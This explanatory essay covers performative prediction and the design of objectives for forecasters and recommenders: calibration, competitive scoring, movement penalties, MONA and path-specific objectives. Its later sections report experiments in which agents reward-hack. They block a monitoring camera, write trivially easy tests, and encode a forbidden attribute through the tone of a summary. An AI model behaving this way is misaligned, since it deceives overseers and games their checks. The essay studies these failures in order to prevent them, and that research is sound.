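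To train the model, the school would first assign decisions at random and record the outcomes. The algorithm then looks for an objective and a rule whose results the model predicts incorrectly, corrects the model, and repeats. Earlier methods for finding performative optima assumed that responses to decisions were mild and highly structured, such as linear ones, but this method makes no assumption about how decisions affect outcomes. With an extension, the guarantee also holds when the mix of students changes in some ways unrelated to the model.

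The method covers only outcomes with two possible values and decisions that leave a person's features unchanged, so it excludes strategic classification. Random assignment may be acceptable for tutoring but usually isn't for life-saving treatment. The forecasts themselves also must not affect the outcome, as they would if teachers read that a student has a 70% chance of leaving without tutoring and lowered their expectations.

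The model also doesn't determine which objective is right. Kim and Perdomo point out that two people who want opposite outcomes can use the same predictions. A video service could use them to find the items most likely to give its users a taste for clickbait, or the items least likely to change their tastes.

Forecasts can also come without any plan for using them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to give educators a risk score for every student in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department maintained that the scores could lead to interventions that kept students in school, but it gave schools no rules for acting on them and didn't systematically record how schools responded.

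Without those records, nobody could fill in a table like the one above. If a student with a high score graduated, the forecast may have been wrong or the school may have helped. For the same reason, the department couldn't have calculated a performative optimum from the scores and graduation records alone, whatever loss it chose.

Such systems may still work. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and others that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Those experiments test whether deploying a system helps students, which accuracy alone can't establish.

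### Costs to the people the model judges

Even when accuracy is worth having, the performatively optimal policy may achieve it in a way that leaves other people worse off. In the earlier video service example, creators will put in up to 2 units of effort polishing their videos to get above the service's threshold. Suppose the original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that channels above 5 are good and the rest are bad.

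| Threshold | Channels misclassified | Average effort a good creator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.4 |

The service's optimum is a threshold of 7 because its loss counts only misclassification. If misclassifying a channel were as bad as one unit of a good creator's effort, 6 would be better. Half the channels are good, so the combined loss per channel would be 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 at a threshold of 6, compared with 0.20 at either 5 or 7.

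The last column of the table shows the social burden, the average cost that people who deserve a positive decision must bear to get one. Milli and colleagues introduced this measure in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018). *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) reports that the earlier work showed the burden to be lower at a Nash equilibrium than at a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side moves first and anticipates the other's response, as a firm does when it chooses the performative optimum. Stable rules are closely related to Nash equilibria. In the example, every threshold from 6 to 7 is stable, so a stable rule never imposes a higher burden than the optimum and usually imposes a lower one.

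The result from Jagadeesan and colleagues mentioned earlier compares the standard assumption, that everybody knows the rule and responds to it perfectly, with other assumptions that meet two conditions: nobody spends more on changing their features than a positive decision is worth, and lowering the threshold never turns anyone's acceptance into a rejection. With a single score and mild further conditions, the optimal threshold under the standard assumption is at least as high as under any of the others, so the burden is at least as great. The result compares the optimal rules under different assumptions about people, so it doesn't mean that the optimal rule is more burdensome than every other rule the firm could use.

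The standard assumption also fits the evidence badly. If everyone responded perfectly, scores would bunch at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their best loans, but the scores showed no such pattern. In a field experiment in Kenya, people earned a reward if an app classified them as high-income. When they knew exactly how the app worked, they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but their responses varied widely.

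A firm that relies on the wrong assumption can do badly even by its own measure. Suppose that only 40% of creators at every score polish their videos. The threshold of 7, which the service chose because it expected creators to polish, now shuts out the good creators who started between 5 and 7 and don't polish, so the service misclassifies 12% of channels. With a threshold of 5, it would misclassify only 8%, and good creators would need no extra effort.

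A firm could include the burden in its objective. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) shows how to control the trade-off between accuracy and such social effects by adding a penalty during training. But someone still has to decide how much a creator's effort matters compared with a misclassified channel, and the firm can't work that out from its accuracy figures.

### The version that survives

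The company's argument does establish that if a loss or reward ranks every available model by how good its consequences really are, the performatively optimal model is the right choice. That is close to true by definition, at least for people who think that only consequences matter, but it still rules out defending a model by its accuracy on old records or by its stability, as the bus company and the hospital show. It also means that changing people can't be wrong in itself, since the patients who get follow-up care and stay well have changed too.

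A score that is a good guide while people stay roughly as they are can become misleading once the model can change them. A company therefore shouldn't necessarily seek the performative optimum for the loss or reward it already uses. For example, forecast error is a sensible way to compare two mortality models that have no effect on treatment. But once the forecasts determine treatment, the model that leads to more deaths scores better on that measure. Looking further ahead makes this problem worse, because the optimiser can then choose among more populations, including those for which the score is most misleading.

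The defence is especially weak for a recommender that maximises engagement. Its designers would have to show that higher engagement means a better outcome even when the users' tastes have changed, and to do that they would have to say whose tastes count. The clickbait service's reward of 0.9 doesn't settle that question. A designer may be right to consider what a feed will do to its users, but that is a reason to find out whether they would be better off, which the reward doesn't measure.

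## Objectives that count consequences without paying for easier users

A designer may want a model to anticipate its effects on people, but not to score better by making them easier to predict or please. Researchers have proposed several changes to the objective that might achieve this. Some help only with forecasts and others only with recommendations.

### Requiring calibrated forecasts

The simplest rule for a forecaster is to allow only calibrated models. In the loan example, only θ = 0.25 is calibrated, and its performative risk is about 0.004 higher than the optimum. Under this rule the bank no longer gains by exaggerating, but it still influences its applicants, since 75% of the better group repay and only 70% would if it forecast 50% for everybody.

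The increase in loss can be far larger. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo describes an event whose probability ends up one percentage point closer to 50% than almost any forecast of it. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated but has an expected loss of about 0.25, the highest possible. Forecasting 0% or 100% has a loss of only 0.01. Perdomo takes this as a reason to want more than calibration. Somebody worried about steering could reply that the extreme forecasts do better only because they make the event almost impossible or almost certain, and that the rule is meant to stop forecasters from gaining this way. Which view is right depends on what the event is, for example a recovery or a bank run.

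Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a forecaster who passes a rich enough set of calibration tests is performatively stable. The rule therefore has the same faults as stable models. In the hospital where doctors withdraw treatment after a high forecast of death, forecasts of 60% and 95% are both calibrated, and the 95% forecast has the lower loss even though it leads to more deaths. The rule also doesn't discourage clickbait, because a service could predict every click perfectly under either feed.

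Tsoy and colleagues show that under negative feedback, no forecast can both be calibrated and leave people as they would have been without it. In the road example, the calibrated forecast is a 60.8% chance of a clear road, but without forecasts the road would be clear 70% of the time. To keep it clear that often, the navigation service would have to announce a 30% chance.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

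Instead of restricting the forecasts, a designer can change what the forecaster earns. Hudson does this by scoring several forecasters on their accuracy relative to each other. Suppose two forecasters assess the bank's applicants, using θ₁ and θ₂, and the applicants respond to the average. The first forecaster's loss minus the second's is

(1 − ε)(θ₁² − θ₂²) − 2μ(θ₁ − θ₂)

With μ = ε = 0.2, this is lowest at θ₁ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, whatever the second forecaster does. Both forecasters therefore choose the calibrated model, because making the applicants more predictable would help the rival just as much.

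Competition also protects a decision maker who is choosing between actions. In the earlier example, an expert reported 20% instead of 50% for action A to steer the decision maker towards action B. If there is also an honest expert, and the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, the decision maker takes A. The dishonest expert then gets a logarithmic score of −0.92, and the honest one gets −0.69. If both experts lied, either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth.

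The decision maker has to describe the actions in enough detail for this to work. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but doesn't specify the dish. A forecaster who predicts a disappointing lunch could lead the professor to order something cheap, and so still affect the outcome. Listing every dish at every restaurant makes the set of actions very large, but Hudson shows that the professor can search it by repeatedly halving it. The basic scheme also gives forecasters little reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes. To reward accuracy about those actions, the decision maker has to choose partly at random, though only among actions they would be willing to take.

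Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, training the forecasters so that they could learn to influence the choice. A forecaster without a rival became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Its accuracy over all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker did better. Competitive scoring also removed manipulation from a model that had already learned it. Nobody has yet shown this with real data. A recommender could also use honest forecasts to find the items most likely to convert its users.

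### Charging for movement

A penalty on movement can apply to forecasts and recommendations alike. Suppose the bank adds λ(εθ)² to its loss, where εθ is how far it moves each group's repayment rate from what it would be if the bank forecast 50% for everybody. Its best model is then

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε + λε²)

With λ = 5, this gives 0.25, the calibrated model. With λ = 10, it gives 0.20, the same as supervised learning, so the penalty has made the forecasts too cautious instead of exaggerated. As λ grows further, the forecasts approach 50% for everyone and give the bank no information.

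A penalty strength that works for one use can do harm in another. In the hospital example, a forecast above 30% leads to follow-up care that cuts the return rate from 40% to 10%. A forecast of 31% has a loss of 0.134, while the best forecast that doesn't trigger follow-up has a loss of 0.25. Preventing those returns moves the rate by 0.3, so the penalty is 0.09λ. Once λ exceeds about 1.3, the best-scoring model leaves patients without follow-up, so the λ of 5 that made the bank's forecasts calibrated would be far too strong here.

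For the clickbait service, the natural penalty is a charge for each converted user. All clickbait earns 0.9 per visit and all quality 0.6, so a charge above 0.3 per visit for every converted user makes quality optimal. If the service instead paid once, on the first visit after conversion, the fee would have to exceed

g/(1 − γ) − c/(pγ)

where g is the extra reward per visit from a converted user, c the reward given up by one attempt, and p its chance of success. At a discount factor of 0.9 the fee must be above 2.33, but at 0.99 it must be above 29. A single fee would therefore protect casual users and leave loyal ones exposed.

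Dean and Morgenstern study a recommender whose only objective is to keep users' tastes unchanged. In their model, a taste drifts towards items the user likes, so the recommender can hold it steady by alternating items that pull in opposite directions. Suppose η = 0.2 and the two nearest items lie on either side of a user's taste, each with an affinity of 0.8. If the service alternates them, the taste swings back and forth by about 5° and the service earns about 0.77 per visit. If it showed only one of them, it would eventually earn almost 1 per visit.

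Preserving a user's taste requires a catalogue with suitable items on every side of it. The service must also know that taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the service can infer it from the user's reactions, even though each recommendation also shifts the taste.

### Looking less far ahead

Converting a user lowers reward now and raises it later, so the designer could make the system discount future reward more heavily. In the clickbait example, any discount factor below 2/3 makes quality optimal. Discounting doesn't help the bank, because its applicants have already reacted by the time it scores its first forecast.

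A short horizon also leaves out long-term effects that people want. With the same numbers, a music service with a discount factor below 2/3 would never introduce its listeners to difficult quartets. The bus company that cut its service to nothing considered only its present passengers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover some of this foresight from a person. Their system, which they built with long-running AI agents in mind, maximises only

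immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on. Suppose that a music teacher gives each quartet an approval of 0.5. The quartet then scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, more than the familiar song's 0.6, and the service plays it. If nobody approves of clickbait, it scores 0.3 and loses. The two cases had identical rewards, and the approval supplies the judgement that separates them.

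In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent in a gridworld had to push a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could get credit for pushing in both. Agents with a short horizon and good advice did the task as intended, while those with a longer horizon learned to block the camera. With poorer advice, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but the researchers still found one at which the agents did it well without cheating.

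The method can miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, and it doesn't prevent gains that arrive in one step, such as the approval a chatbot gets for flattering someone. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need the method. None of their experiments involved people whose tastes could change.

### Cutting the route through tastes

A system could also keep its long horizon and earn nothing from changed tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal graph, in which arrows lead from each quantity to the ones it affects. A simple version for a recommender has two routes from a recommendation to the reward:

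recommendation → item the user sees → reward

recommendation → user's later tastes → reward

They call tastes a delicate part of the state because good tastes are hard to specify and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. Their method removes the arrow from recommendations to tastes in the causal diagram, then maximises the effect that recommendations have on the reward through the remaining paths.

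To calculate that effect, choose a default action, such as showing a quality item. Then work out the reward for the action under consideration, but wherever the calculation uses the person's later tastes, insert the tastes they would have had after the default. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the result equals the path-specific effect plus a constant. Since the constant doesn't change which action is best, removing the route amounts to scoring by unshifted tastes:

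path-specific objective = reward from the action, with tastes as they would be after the default

In the clickbait example, users stay discerning under the default. Clickbait therefore counts for 0.3 on every visit, however many users it would convert, and quality counts for 0.6. Recommending quality is optimal at every discount factor, with no penalty weight to tune. The service earns 6 from quality instead of the 7.91 it would have earned by converting users. It can still plan ahead in other ways, for example by building loyalty through good recommendations.

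For the bank, cutting the causal path from forecasts to applicants' behaviour leaves only the learning term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), where φ is the default model. If the default forecasts 50% for everybody, this gives the supervised model again, at a loss of 0.011. The same cut would hurt the bus company, which would again reduce service as if no passengers would leave. The company ought to count passengers' response to the timetable, so a designer has to decide which causal paths to cut.

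A path-specific objective doesn't reward the system for keeping people as they are. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can take a long route for a reward of 1 or a short one for 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while one with a path-specific objective takes the long route unless the person happens to have fallen in already. Similarly, the recommender would show clickbait to a user who had developed a taste for it elsewhere.

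It would also do so if it had caused the taste by accident. In the variant where discerning users score clickbait at 0.65, the path-specific policy shows them clickbait because they like it slightly better, and this converts them. Farquhar and colleagues' guarantee covers only incentives, so it protects people only if side effects are unlikely to harm them.

Their experiment used the simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones tend to cause more because they show people the same topics repeatedly. The mix of users changed about as quickly as before, because the researchers had deliberately left loyalty out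 of the delicate state. A service with this objective could therefore still gain by keeping the users who were easiest to please.

### Measuring something other than engagement

If a company instead asked users later whether they were glad they had used the service, converted users would say they were glad of the clickbait. Adding the survey to the reward would therefore strengthen the incentive to convert them. The results would also improve if dissatisfied users left and the survey reached only those who stayed. Outcomes that depend less on taste are harder to improve in these ways. If the hospital that forecasts deaths minimised deaths instead of forecast error, it would prefer the forecast of 60%, which keeps treatment going.

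An outside measure works best when the system can't optimise it. In another MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score was high while its code did badly on a separate set of tests. The separate tests revealed the problem because training hadn't used them. A company that used its welfare survey to choose between versions of a recommender would lose some of this protection, because it would be selecting for whatever raises survey scores.

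Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found a related problem when they based approval on outcomes. A model had to summarise a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data the researchers built, nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training led the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, while the short-horizon version with independent approval did not. The hints returned when the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The researchers also discuss a proposal by Liang and others to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated results of a chatbot's advice before they judge it, and the same worry applies to that proposal.

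### Choosing a baseline population

A charge for moving people has to specify where they started. In the loan example, the starting point was a bank that forecasts 50% for everybody. If the penalty instead measures movement from the applicants whom some earlier model θ₀ produced, it becomes λε²(θ − θ₀)², and the best model is

θ = (μ + λε²θ₀)/(1 − 2ε + λε²)

| Baseline population | Best θ at λ = 5 | Best θ at λ = 10 | Limit as λ grows |
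|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 50% for everybody | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Supervised model | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.200 |
| Stable model | 0.313 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Performatively optimal model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Penalising change from the present population favours whoever steered people before the rule existed. A bank that has already reached the optimum by exaggerating can stay there without penalty, however heavily the rule penalises change, even though a bank that started under the rule would be penalised for the same exaggeration.

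The path-specific objective has the same weakness if its default is the users' present tastes. Suppose an earlier system has converted 35% of users, and the service must choose one feed for everyone. With tastes held fixed at present values, clickbait yields 0.51 per visit and quality 0.46. The service would switch to clickbait and convert the remaining users, even though it would have no incentive to change anyone's taste.

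Carroll and colleagues offer the random recommender in their penalty for taste shifts as an approximation to having no recommender at all. In the clickbait example, though, a random feed is half clickbait and converts half the users. The table scores each feed in the three ways that Carroll and colleagues added together with equal weight:

| Average score per visit | Only quality | Only clickbait |
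|---|---|---|
| By the tastes each feed produces | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| By the initial tastes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| By tastes after random recommendations | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Clickbait still wins because the supposedly neutral baseline has already changed half the users' tastes. Using only the initial tastes would have produced a tie. However, these users are unusually easy to convert, and the same penalty greatly reduced taste shifts in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

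Even for ordinary prediction, the choice of test population can reverse a result. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* considers models with more parameters than data points. When people's responses reinforce existing trends, the lowest achievable risk falls when measured on data from before deployment but rises when measured on data that deployment has shifted.

A designer could avoid depending on earlier systems by using people whom no recommender has influenced, but there may be few of them. Friends, schools and advertising would also have shaped their tastes, so the designer would still have to explain why those influences should count as neutral.

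### Estimating tastes that nobody observed

Once the designer has chosen a baseline, the company has to estimate what users' tastes would have been under it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone generally can't identify the path-specific effect. The objective combines the consequences of one action with the tastes that would have followed another, and no user experiences both. A simulator can calculate the combination, but only if it represents users correctly.

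Carroll and colleagues' neural network infers tastes from records that contain only choices, so they have to assume how people with given tastes choose among items. In their simulation, the network still predicted tastes fairly well when this assumption was somewhat wrong. The wrong assumption also made the network worse at predicting choices, and a real company could check how well it predicts choices. But real tastes may depend on beliefs that the simulation left out, and a new recommender could lead users into situations that the old records don't cover.

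Companies don't need a user model to limit changes they can measure directly. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) describes a method that lowers performative risk by deploying slightly different models and measuring how the resulting population change affects the loss. A bank could use similar trials to estimate how much its forecasts change repayment rates, then apply the movement penalty without a theory of why applicants respond. The method guarantees only a model that small changes can't improve to first order, which may not be the best one available. Such trials also wouldn't show whether a recommender's users had changed their tastes or just clicked on what was easiest to find.

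### Leaving room for welcome change

Even a perfect estimate of the tastes users would otherwise have had wouldn't show whether their new tastes were worse. The penalty that stops a service from converting users to clickbait also stops it from teaching them to like quartets. The path-specific objective has a similar problem, because it would score quartets only by the tastes of listeners who hadn't yet learned to enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues don't want a recommender that actively keeps tastes static, and propose a list of shifts that designers consider safe. Their method would penalize shifts outside the list, including good ones that nobody had thought to add.

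Advance approval is more flexible, because a teacher can approve of quartets without approving of every change in taste. But the teacher then has to decide which tastes the service may cultivate, and users may disagree with the choice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that their method leaves an agent with a reason to make its actions look good to whoever approves them. A music service trained this way might learn to play the quartets that most impress the teacher, whether or not its listeners would come to enjoy them.
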